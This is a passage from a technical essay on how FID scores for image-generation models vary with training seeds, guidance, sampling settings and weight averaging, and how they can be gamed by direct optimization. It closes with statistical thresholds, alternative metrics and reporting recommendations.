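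The saving from a lucky seed also appears with other scores, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 for the DINOv2 distance and up to 2.9 for density and coverage on SiT-L.

### Does the loss vary between seeds too?

*The FID Lottery* shows that FID varies between equivalent training runs, but it reports neither likelihood nor training loss, so it doesn't show that likelihood stays constant across those runs. Apparently nobody has published both FID and likelihood for a large set of networks that differ only in their seeds.

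The closest work is a study of ensembles by Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* They trained five diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, then measured FID with 10,000 images and the denoising loss on held-out images. They also tried three variations: averaging the five networks' predictions at every denoising step, starting training with larger weights at the network's output, and leaving two of the ten classes out of each network's training data.

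| CIFAR-10 networks | FID | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, average of five | 4.79 | 0.0284 |
| Standard, best of five | 4.65 | 0.0282 |
| Predictions of all five averaged | 4.98 | 0.0280 |
| Larger initial output weights, average of five | 5.07 | 0.0283 |
| Two classes left out, average of five | 9.65 | 0.0289 |

The standard deviation of FID across the five standard networks was 0.08, or 1.7% of their FID of 4.79, similar to the SiT figures. But with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, sample-size bias probably accounts for about half of that 4.79. Without the bias, the standard deviation would be about twice as large as a percentage of FID.

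The loss had a standard deviation of 0.0005, or 1.8%. This figure includes variation between repeated measurements of the same network, because each measurement uses random noise levels and random noise. The study therefore can't show how much the loss varies between seeds, or whether it varies as much as FID does.

Larger initial output weights raised FID by 0.28, more than three times the standard deviation between seeds, but barely changed the loss. Leaving out two classes doubled FID but raised the loss by only 0.0005. Averaging the predictions improved the loss and generally the likelihood, but made FID slightly worse.

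Averaging improves the loss by a small amount compared with the measurement noise, but the improvement has a mathematical basis. The loss is a squared error, and the squared error of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the individual squared errors. No such rule applies to FID. In another test, Razafindralambo and colleagues added random errors to a network's predictions, which changed the loss about as much as averaging did but changed FID substantially and erratically.

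They also trained four networks on FFHQ portraits and report a mean FID of 24.20 with a standard deviation of 5.70. This standard deviation is far larger than for CIFAR-10, possibly because training with batches of only four images made the runs less stable. However, at least one of the figures must be wrong, because the best of the four had an FID of 21.7, and four numbers with that mean and minimum can't have a standard deviation above about 5.

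Within a single training run, FID can keep improving long after the loss has leveled off or even started to rise. On CIFAR-10, Razafindralambo and colleagues saw the validation loss drop sharply and then level off, while FID kept improving up to 200,000 steps. In *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026), a model of plankton images reached its lowest validation loss around epoch 100, then the loss slowly rose while FID continued to fall. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the same pattern for a model trained on only 2,048 images.

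The models were overfitting in these last two cases. FID doesn't penalize copies of training images, so their lower FIDs don't necessarily mean they were better models.

### Guidance

Guidance can change FID far more than the training seed does. In the usual method, classifier-free guidance, the network makes two predictions at each denoising step, one using the class label and one without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

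$$s_{\text{guided}} = (1+w)\,s(x\,|\,y) - w\,s(x)$$

Here s(x|y) is the prediction for class y, s(x) is the prediction without a class, and w is the guidance strength. If w is 0, there is no guidance.

*The FID Lottery* uses a simplified model in its appendix to show how guidance can improve FID. The model assumes that the features are Gaussian and have the same covariance with and without the label. Guidance of strength w then moves the mean feature of a class from μ_y to (1 + w)μ_y − wμ₀, where μ₀ is the mean without a label. Suppose that μ₀ is 0 and that the mean feature of a class is 4 for the network's images and 5 for real images. The mean term of the FID is 1 without guidance. It falls to 0 at w = 0.25, where the network's mean is 5, and returns to 1 at w = 0.5, where the mean is 6. FID therefore improves with guidance up to a best strength, then gets worse.

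Dufour and colleagues searched for the best strength for each of the 250 combinations of training seed and sampling seed. They computed FID at two strengths within a range, discarded the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeated this until the range was narrow. Each search took about 14 FID evaluations.

Tuned guidance lowered the mean FID from 34.74 to 7.42, a drop of about 60 times the standard deviation between training seeds. The coefficient of variation between seeds fell from 1.26% to 0.67%. Guidance also moved 8 of the 25 networks by at least five places in the FID ranking, and the rank correlation between guided and unguided FIDs was 0.73.

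Guidance reduced the relative spread of FID, but it didn't make the networks more alike on every metric. With DINOv2 features, the coefficient of variation rose from 0.86% without guidance to 0.94% with it. The search minimized FID with Inception features. Precision, density and coverage, which use the same features, also became more consistent, but recall became less consistent.

Guidance also made the images less varied. Recall fell from 0.314 to 0.135, although precision rose from 0.485 to 0.843. The guided model has a clearly better FID here, but whether it is the better model depends on how much one values variety.

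Guidance doesn't change the likelihood reported for the unguided model, because that calculation uses the original prediction s(x|y) or s(x) and the weights stay the same. A paper can therefore list a likelihood and a guided FID side by side even though they measure different distributions of images.

One could put the guided prediction into the ODE and compute a likelihood for that instead. One can't simply combine the likelihoods of the two unguided predictions, however. People often describe guidance as sampling from a distribution proportional to

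$$p(x\,|\,y)^{1+w}\,p(x)^{-w}$$

but Razafindralambo and colleagues explain that this is only approximately true. The sampler combines the predictions at every noise level, and combining two noisy distributions generally gives a different result from combining the clean distributions and then adding noise. They prove this with a simple example using Gaussians.

### Other sampling settings

Changing the number of denoising steps also changes FID, even when the weights stay the same. *Learning to Discretize Denoising Diffusion ODEs* (2024) optimizes where to place a small number of steps. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID was 17.34 with four network evaluations per image, 13.22 with five, 12.48 with six and 12.04 with seven. Each figure is an average over five runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.22.

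More sampling steps don't always improve FID. In Lee and Kim's experiment with the same model, described earlier, going from 15 to 50 steps made FID worse on everyday photographs. With very few steps, numerical errors visibly damage the images, so removing these errors improves FID. Beyond that point, extra steps make the samples match the network's own distribution more closely, including its faults. The ODE likelihood doesn't depend on the number of sampling steps, because a separate numerical solver calculates it.

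One extra sampling step can change FID substantially. *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (Song and Ermon, 2020) studied an early relative of diffusion models whose samples contained leftover noise with a standard deviation of about 1% of the pixel range. Removing this noise with a final denoising step lowered the CIFAR-10 FID from 31.75 to 10.87, although the images looked the same and the Inception Score got slightly worse. For an older version of the model, the same step raised FID from 25.32 to 29.8, so its effect depends on the other errors in the images.

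Autoregressive models have different settings. At each position, the network gives a probability for every possible value, and the sampler can adjust these before drawing one. A temperature T replaces each probability p_i with

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 favours likely values. For example, T = 0.5 turns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% into 78%, 20% and 2%. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely values and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Both methods make unlikely values rarer, which can prevent errors but also reduces variety, so FID can rise or fall.

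The likelihood normally reported for such a model uses the original probabilities, not the truncated ones used in top-k sampling. Suppose a model generates images as sequences of 1,024 colour codes, as Image-GPT does, and the true next code is among the k most likely 99.9% of the time, independently at each position. Only 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 36%, of real images would then consist entirely of codes that top-k sampling permits. The other 64% would have zero probability, making the forward KL infinite. Yet top-k sampling might make the generated images look better and lower their FID.

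### Jumps between checkpoints

FID can also jump between checkpoints of a single training run. Song and Ermon computed FID every 5,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity portraits. The training loss typically fell steadily, but FID often fluctuated strongly. Images from the same checkpoint tended to share a colour tint, which changed between checkpoints.

Each FID used only 1,000 images, which adds random error and a large bias. But the FIDs for a steadier version of the same model also used 1,000 images, so sample size can't explain the difference between the two versions.

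A tint shared by all the generated images can affect FID much more than the loss. It shifts every image's features in a similar direction, so the shift doesn't average out as more images are generated. The loss adds up errors over all the pixel values, and the average levels of the three colour channels are only 3 of the 3,072 independent quantities that describe a CIFAR-10 image, so errors in them can have little effect on the total.

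A tint may barely change likelihood either. Suppose the average brightness of real images is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 on a 0–255 scale, and a model's images are perfect except that they are all 6 levels too bright. If brightness is independent of everything else in the image, the forward KL is (6/30)²/2 = 0.02 nats, or 0.00001 bits per dimension.

The weights keep moving late in training because each step follows a small random batch of images and random noise. The usual remedy is to generate images with an average of recent weights, called an exponential moving average (EMA). After each training step, one updates the averaged weights θ′ using the current weights θ:

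$$\theta' \leftarrow m\,\theta' + (1-m)\,\theta$$

Song and Ermon set m to 0.999, so the average reaches back roughly 1,000 steps. Averaging made FID much steadier, removed the tints and lowered FID in most cases. FID is steadier because each averaged network has smaller random errors than the raw weights, not because successive averages overlap. After 5,000 steps, the old average contributes only 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%, to the new one.

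*The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (2018) reports that averaged GAN weights gave clearly better FIDs than raw weights throughout training on CIFAR-10. The averaged and raw networks produced images of the same objects, but the colour and texture could differ. A plain average over a growing part of the run gradually got worse, presumably because it included too many outdated weights.

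Later work found that weight averaging doesn't always remove the tints. *Easing Color Shifts in Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2023) traces them to errors in the network's prediction of an image's average value. In one test, weight averaging corrected the mean of these values across generated images but not their variance. In another it didn't help, possibly because training had been too short. The results suggest that weight averaging won't be enough for large enough images. A modified network reduced the tints with or without weight averaging.

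The length of the average matters as well. In *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023), Karras and colleagues studied this with a different weighting, in which the weights from step τ count in proportion to τ^γ. The average then covers a fixed share of the training so far instead of a fixed number of steps. They define its length as the standard deviation of this weighting over time, divided by the total training time:

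$$\sigma_{\text{rel}} = \sqrt{\frac{\gamma+1}{(\gamma+2)^2(\gamma+3)}}$$

*LipDiffuser* (2025), which applies the method to a speech model, gives a γ of about 6.94 for a length of 10% and about 16.97 for 5%. One regularly saves averages of these two lengths during training and can later combine the saved copies to approximate an average of almost any other length without retraining.

Karras and colleagues used this to measure how FID depends on the averaging length for ImageNet images of 512 by 512 pixels. The best length for one early configuration was 9% of training, but FID wasn't very sensitive to it, because different parts of the network had different optimal lengths. In their later configurations, these optimal lengths were closer together and FID was much more sensitive to the choice. The best length also grew slowly during training, even as a share of the steps so far. *Exploring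 Magnitude Preservation and Rotation Modulation in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) also describes performance as strongly dependent on this setting. Two papers that train identical networks but average the weights over different lengths could therefore report different FIDs.

Weight averaging doesn't remove the variation between training runs. The SiT networks in *The FID Lottery* used averaged weights, and their FID still had a standard deviation of 0.44 between runs. Averaging can cancel random movement of the weights within one run, but not differences between runs that persist throughout training.

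## When does a difference in FID show that one model is better?

Suppose two image generators have nearly equal likelihoods, but one has an FID of 2.0 and the other 2.2. The gap may be due to chance, such as a lucky training seed, or to a real difference between their images that barely affects likelihood. Even if the difference is real, the generator with the lower FID may not be better, because FID can fall without the images improving.

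### Chance or a real difference?

Retraining a model with the same recipe can change its FID. Across 25 SiT networks trained from one recipe, FID ranged from 33.59 to 35.69, yet most papers report a single score from a single network. According to *The FID Lottery*, a shift of half a point is enough to reorder the ranking of published models, so many reported improvements could be due to chance.

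The evidence for a real difference is strongest for the largest swings. Esfandiari and colleagues used the same two trained networks at every switching point, so training seeds can't explain why the CIFAR-10 FID rose from 2.01 to 6.86. Nichol and Dhariwal's two ImageNet models had equal likelihoods but FIDs of 19.2 and 56.7. If retraining changes FID by about 1.3%, as it does for SiT, that gap is nearly 50 times the standard deviation expected from seeds. Betzalel and colleagues trained each network only once, so it is harder to tell whether the jumps they saw on NotImageNet32 reflect real differences.

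Whether variation between training seeds counts as noise depends on the claim. A network trained with a lucky seed produces images closer to the reference set, and this advantage persists in each new set of images. Someone choosing which of two trained networks to release can therefore ignore training seeds and consider only the variation between sets of images from the same network. For SiT, that variation was about 0.4% of FID, so a gap of 1.1% is enough for 95% confidence. Someone claiming that a new training method is better needs a larger gap, because the next network trained with that method may have a less lucky seed.

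### How large must the gap be?

Suppose two methods are equally good and each FID varies between training runs with a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 1.3%, the median for SiT. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.3%, or 1.84%. For roughly normal variation, 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations, so the gap must exceed 1.96 × 1.84% = 3.6%. With N training runs per method, one compares the averages, and the required gap is

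$$\text{gap} = 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}\;\times\;\text{CoV}\times FID$$

| Training runs per method | Required gap | Gap at an FID of 2 | Required gap if the CoV comes from these runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.07 | – |
| 3 | 2.1% | 0.04 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.03 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.02 | 1.2% |
| 25 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.7% |

The last column assumes that the CoV estimated from the runs is 1.3%. It is stricter because it uses Student's t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from only a few runs.

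If single runs of two methods give FIDs of 2.00 and 1.95, the 2.5% gap is inconclusive. With a known coefficient of variation of 1.3%, three runs per method would be enough to tell them apart, provided the averages stayed at these values. Telling 15.0 from 14.9 would take 30 runs per method.

The threshold limits false alarms, but a comparison can still miss a real improvement. If one method is truly 3.6% better, a comparison of single runs will clear the threshold only about half the time. The true difference must be about 5% for such a comparison to clear it 80% of the time.

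*The FID Lottery* gives several thresholds. Its abstract calls gaps below about 1.3% inconclusive, its advice to practitioners says 2%, and another passage says twice the CoV, or about 3% to 4%. With a CoV of 1.3%, two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 1.3% about 48% of the time, by more than 2% about 28% of the time, and by more than 4% only 3% of the time. The paper also gives a 95% interval for one method's average FID of ±0.0254 × FID/√N, which is ±0.38 at an FID of 15 when N = 1. The interval for the difference between two methods is √2 times wider, so the threshold here is 3.6% rather than 2.5%.

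The 1.3% comes from one family of models trained on one dataset. Within that family, the middle 80% of the measured CoVs ranged from 0.88% to 1.73%, which would put the single-run threshold between 2.4% and 4.8%. Tuning the guidance separately for each network and set of images lowered the CoV to 0.67%, which would put the threshold at 1.9%.

At an FID near 2, the random choice of images may matter more than the training seed. The guided SiT networks had a standard deviation of 0.027 between sets of images at an FID of 7.4. If that held at an FID of 2, two networks scored once each would need to differ by 0.075 just to account for sampling noise. The 0.07 in the table is therefore a rough minimum, and it would be sensible to score several sets of images per network.

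### Error bars that leave out retraining

Some papers give error bars for FID, but often the wrong kind to support a claim about methods. *Bernoulli Flow Models* (2026) compares its model, BFM, with another model, BLD, on three datasets. It generates 50,000 images with each trained model, then bootstraps by repeatedly drawing 50,000 images from that set, with repeats allowed, and recomputing FID each time.

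| Dataset | FID, BFM | FID, BLD | Gap | Bootstrap standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 5.86 | 6.21 | 5.8% | 0.04 and 0.04 |
| Churches | 5.32 | 5.47 | 2.8% | 0.04 and 0.03 |
| Portraits (FFHQ) | 10.87 | 11.46 | 5.3% | 0.08 and 0.07 |

The gaps on bedrooms and portraits exceed 3.6%, so they would probably remain after retraining if these models vary about as much as SiT does. The gap on churches does not exceed that threshold. BFM has the lower FID on all three datasets, which is some further evidence in its favour.

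Bootstrapping also raises FID. BFM's score on bedrooms is 5.86, but its 95% bootstrap interval runs from 6.03 to 6.22, which excludes the score. Each resample is drawn with replacement and contains only about 63% of the original images, which adds sample-size bias a second time. The width of such an interval is still usable, but its position is biased upward.

*Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) makes clear that its bootstrap intervals apply to a fixed trained generator and do not include variation between training seeds. Its four examples have distances of 0.09, 0.34, 1.94 and 8.44, so ordinary seed variation is very unlikely to change their order.

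*Jet Image Generation in High Energy Physics Using Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a stronger design. It trains each of two models ten times with different seeds and compares their average scores with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. It also checks the distribution of mass in the simulated particle jets, a quantity that physicists care about. One model matched the real distribution for all the types of jet, while the other failed for two of them.

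### Checks besides retraining

More training runs show whether a gap is repeatable. Other checks are needed to find out where it comes from.

FID∞, the FID extrapolated to infinitely many images, can be used to test for sample-size bias. If the gap between two models shrinks towards zero as the number of images grows, the bias produced it. This bias rarely matters for strong ImageNet models at 50,000 images, but it can matter for smaller samples or very different models.

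**A second extractor** tests whether the gap depends on Inception. It should be a network that neither model used during training or tuning. But agreement between two extractors doesn't rule out a lucky seed, since Inception and DINOv2 largely agreed on which SiT networks were lucky.

Precision and recall can show whether a model gained realism or variety. If FID falls while recall rises and precision drops, the model is better only for someone who values the extra variety more than the lost realism.

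Asking people to compare images from the two models is the most direct test of how the images look. But people who see only a handful of images can't tell whether 50% or 60% of a model's images show indoor scenes, so their votes can't replace a measure of variety.

One can also split FID into feature directions, as Lee and Kim did. Besides the shift towards simple compositions, they found that Stable Diffusion's images had only 0.56 times the variance of real images along a direction related to brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings. FID combines these two differences in one number, though many users would consider a narrow range of lighting a fault and might not mind simpler compositions.

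Papers about faster sampling often argue that a method preserves quality because it doesn't raise FID. Lee and Kim point out that this argument fails wherever better images raise FID. On COCO, stronger guidance improved the ImageReward of Stable Diffusion's images but steadily worsened their FID, so an unchanged or lower FID could accompany a loss of quality. Lee and Pak cite a similar case in which the sampling setting with the lowest FID had the worst ImageReward.

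Sampling settings can also reverse a conclusion about training. In *The FID Lottery*, unguided FID was best at the highest learning rate tested for every model size, although 3 of the 10 smallest networks failed to train at that rate. With tuned guidance, a lower rate was best. For the two middle sizes, the rate chosen without guidance made guided FID 8% to 12% worse. One should therefore compare methods under the settings people will use.

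These checks suggest that two FID scores can be compared only if they come from the same software, reference images and number of images. Otherwise, they need to be recomputed first. If the gap is below the threshold for the number of training runs, the methods count as tied. Above it, the methods probably do produce different distributions of images. The one with the lower FID is then better if it also scores better with an independent extractor and either people prefer its images or its images are measurably more varied with no visible loss of quality.

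This rule does not use likelihood. Two models with equal likelihoods can generate very different images, so equal likelihoods are no reason to dismiss a gap in FID as noise.

### When FID is the training target

FID is less trustworthy when someone has optimized it directly. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, found a practical way to do this. The obstacle was that FID requires tens of thousands of images, while a training step can handle only about a thousand. Their method, FD-loss, fine-tunes an existing generator as follows:

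1. Generate a batch of 1,024 images and compute their features.
2. Combine these features with running averages of the mean and covariance from earlier batches.
3. Compute the Fréchet distance between the combined statistics and those of the real images.
4. Adjust the generator to reduce this distance, treating the contribution of earlier batches as fixed.

Fine-tuning one generator without the earlier batches worsened its FID from 3.31 to 3.84, while fine-tuning with them lowered it to 0.81. The best generators reached 0.72 on ImageNet, although they create each image in a single step.

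A generator with an FID of 0.72 scores better than the 50,000 real photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which have an FID of 1.68 against the training set. Sample-size bias accounts for only about 0.6 of that 1.68, so the validation photographs seem to differ slightly from the training ones in content or processing. The generator's score is close to the lowest that 50,000 images normally allow. This means it has matched the means and covariances of the training set almost perfectly, which is a much weaker achievement than making perfect images.

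Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same generator with other extractors, but not with CLIP. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP2, like CLIP, learns to match images with captions. The last two columns give distances relative to those of real validation images, which score 1.

| Extractor used in fine-tuning | FID | Ratio with CLIP | Average ratio, six extractors |
|---|---|---|---|
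| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.3 | 13.7 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.1 | 10.8 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.8 | 4.2 |

Fine-tuning with SigLIP2 more than doubled FID but halved the distance in CLIP features. Yang and colleagues also judged that the models trained with newer extractors rendered objects better than the model with the lowest FID.

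They support that judgement with example images. The only fine-tuned models in their human study, which collected 2,929 votes from 17 people, were those tuned with all three extractors. These models also have very low FIDs. Voters preferred them to the original generators but preferred real photographs to the best of them. This confirms that generated images can have a lower FID than real photographs without looking as good. The study didn't test whether the SigLIP2 model, with an FID of 7.71, looks better than the Inception model, with 0.81.

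In a deliberate stress test, a model trained aggressively on Inception-based scores reached an FID of 2.09 and an Inception Score of 660 (real photographs score 232), but its images had unnatural colours and obvious artifacts.

Precision and recall may not identify such a model. After fine-tuning on Inception features alone, the generator JiT-H had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.68, almost the same as real validation images (0.75 and 0.66). Yet its average ratio over six extractors rose from 7.7 to 10.2 while its FID fell from 1.97 to 0.72.

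### A score that averages several extractors

The ratio in these comparisons is called FDr. For an extractor φ, generated images G, training images T and validation images V, it is

$$FDr_\phi(G) = \frac{FD_\phi(G,T)}{FD_\phi(V,T)}$$

where FD is the Fréchet distance computed with that extractor. Dividing by the score of real photographs puts all extractors on a common scale, which is necessary because their raw distances differ by factors of thousands. FDr⁶ is the average over Inception, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. The distances are squared, so a ratio of 2 means that the generated images are about 1.4 times as far from the training set as real ones, not twice as far.

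A few large ratios can dominate FDr⁶. For the original generator in the table, the ratios are 31.0 with SigLIP2 and 23.3 with CLIP, but only about 2 with Inception and ConvNeXt-v2. The two caption-based networks account for 66% of the average, compared with 2% for Inception. A geometric mean would avoid this, because halving any one ratio would have the same effect. FDr⁶ also keeps the Gaussian formula, and a model that reproduced its training images would score far below 1.

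Yang and colleagues present FDr⁶ as more robust than FID, but not as a replacement for human judgement. They expect some faults to escape all six networks.

### Exploiting a fixed extractor

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *AdvFD* that a generator's FID can improve without its images getting better. They left a trained generator unchanged and added the same noise pattern to all its images, optimizing the pattern only to minimize FID. The noise was clearly visible, but it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56, a 23% improvement that is far above any threshold for seed variation.

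Likelihood would probably expose this trick. Adding a fixed pattern δ to every output turns a model p(x) into p(x − δ), so the probability of a real photograph becomes the original model's probability for that photograph with the noise subtracted. Visible noise makes thousands of pixel values less predictable, which would cost many bits. (The generator in the experiment has no likelihood, so this is a prediction.)

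The same problem arises gradually during training. When Gao and colleagues kept fine-tuning a generator on Inception features from step 50,000 to step 75,000, its ratio with Inception fell by 29.4%, while its ratio with CLIP rose by 8.5%. They call this "Fréchet hacking" and attribute it to fixed extractors, because training does not correct faults that those networks do not detect.

Their remedy, AdvFD, adds a feature extractor that learns alongside the generator. The generator reduces the Fréchet distance in the extractor's features, then the extractor changes its features to increase the distance again, much as a discriminator does in a GAN. The extractor could increase the distance just by multiplying all its features by a large number. To prevent this, they rescale the features so that those of real images always have the same spread.

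They evaluated the result by averaging FDr over ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP, the three extractors not used in training. For one generator, replacing FD-loss with AdvFD lowered this average by 41%, from 5.46 to 3.20, while FID fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. FID has little room to fall at this level, so it can't reflect most of the change.

They also tried two other remedies, and in both cases FID and the average over the held-out extractors moved in opposite directions. Adding a conventional GAN discriminator improved FID from 1.00 to 0.90 but worsened the held-out average from 8.45 to 8.90. A method based on distillation worsened FID to 1.77 but improved the held-out average to 6.75.

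Few researchers train directly on FID, but many use it to choose checkpoints, guidance strengths and network designs. This is a much weaker form of optimization, so it should cause less distortion. Still, if researchers tune their own model on FID and use the competing model as published, they give their own an advantage.

### What the substitutes fix

Each proposed replacement for FID removes some causes of misleading differences and leaves others.

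KID removes FID's sample-size bias and Gaussian assumption, as *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026) notes when explaining why it reports both. But KID still uses the Inception features, which is a serious limitation. In Jia and colleagues' tests on HPDv3, KID's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.52, compared with 0.65 for FID, though with only ten items the difference may be due to chance. *MIND* (2026) proposes another distance between sets of features, because FID needs many images and compares only means and covariances.

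Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD), from Jiralerspong and colleagues, applies the idea of likelihood to features instead of pixels. It needs only generated images, so it also works for GANs:

1. Compute features of the generated, training and test images, normally with DINOv2.
2. Place a round Gaussian at the feature vector of each generated image. The average of these Gaussians serves as the model's density.
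3. Adjust the width of each Gaussian to make the training images as probable as possible.
4. Measure how probable the resulting density makes the test images.

With d features and a constant C that gives a perfect generator a score of zero, the formula is

$$FLD = -\frac{100}{d}\,\log \hat p(\text{test images}) - C$$

The third step detects copying. If a generated image is nearly identical to a training image, the best width for its Gaussian is almost zero. The Gaussian then gives that training image a very high density but adds almost nothing at the test images, so FLD gets worse.

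FLD is roughly a forward KL divergence in feature space. Unlike ordinary likelihood, it isn't dominated by pixel noise. It is also less sensitive than FID to nearly invisible changes. When Jiralerspong and colleagues slightly blurred the images of PFGM++, the best of their CIFAR-10 models, or slightly reduced the number of colour levels, FLD hardly changed. FID, even with DINOv2 features, was worse for the altered images than for those of a weaker model.

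But FLD, like likelihood, barely penalizes a model for occasionally generating garbage. If 10% of a model's images were pure noise, their Gaussians would lie far from the test images. The score would be about the same as if the model had generated 10% fewer images, whereas FID would rise noticeably.

For ordinary models, FLD and a Fréchet distance with the same DINOv2 features mostly agree. Among the 23 models that Jiralerspong and colleagues tested on three datasets, the two scores rank only 6 of the 79 possible pairs differently. FLD's main advantages are therefore that it detects copying and works with 10,000 images.

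Jia and colleagues replace recognition features with codes from a network trained to reconstruct images, so the codes retain texture and sharpness. Their Codebook Histogram Distance (CHD) converts each image into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096 and compares how often each code, and each pair of neighbouring codes, occurs in real and generated images. CHD stabilises with about 1,000 images, and its rank correlation with the HPDv3 ratings was 0.87. The comparison somewhat favours CHD, because the paper's choices of vocabulary size and distance formula also did well on these same collections of ratings.

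| Score | What it removes or reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| FID∞ | Most sample-size bias | Inception features, Gaussian formula, reward for copying |
| KID | Sample-size bias, Gaussian formula | Inception features, reward for copying |
| FDr⁶ | Dependence on one extractor | Gaussian formula, sample-size bias, reward for copying |
| FLD | Gaussian formula, reward for copying, need for large samples | Dependence on one extractor, tolerance of occasional garbage |
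| CHD | Recognition features, Gaussian formula, need for large samples | Dependence on one set of codes, reward for copying |

All of these scores still vary between training runs, because the trained networks themselves differ. They also depend on guidance and other sampling settings.

### The case for keeping FID

FID tracks large improvements well. *The FID Lottery* shows the same scenes drawn by SiT networks with FIDs from 43 down to 3.6, and the images clearly improve as FID falls. FID also carries some information among strong models. For the 22 earlier ImageNet systems that Yang and colleagues re-evaluated, with FIDs between 1.0 and 2.7, the rank correlation between FID and FDr⁶ is about 0.65. A few models account for much of the disagreement. One has the worst FDr⁶ of the 22, even though its FID of 1.53 beats more than half of the others.

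Once someone has computed the statistics of the reference set, calculating FID for 50,000 new images also takes little time compared with generating them. This is a clear advantage over human studies, but a small one over KID or FLD, which need no more images than FID does.

The best argument for FID is that researchers have published scores since 2017, so they can compare a new score with almost a decade of results. This comparison only works for large differences, because details of the evaluation vary between papers. Yang and colleagues re-scored all the earlier systems in the same set-up and warn that their figures may differ slightly from the published ones. Anyone who wants to claim a small improvement over an older model has to regenerate the older model's images and score both models with the same code.

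### What to report

A paper that uses FID to claim an improvement should include the following:

1. The evaluation set-up: the version of the Inception network, the resizing method, the file format, the reference set and the number of images.
2. The mean and standard deviation of FID over at least three training runs per method, and preferably five. The best run is not a fair summary, since the best of ten equivalent runs is typically about 2% better than their average. If retraining the full model costs too much, retraining a smaller version gives a rough CoV.
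3. The average over several sets of generated images, not the lowest score among them.
4. The guidance strength and how precisely it was tuned, with equal tuning for every method. For SiT, an error of 0.05 in the strength changed FID about as much as drawing new images did.
5. FID∞ or KID, one distance from an extractor that played no part in training or tuning, and a measure of variety such as recall or coverage.
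6. A statement of whether anyone used FID or Inception features to train the model or select the checkpoint.
7. For any claim that the images look better, a blind comparison by people that includes real photographs.
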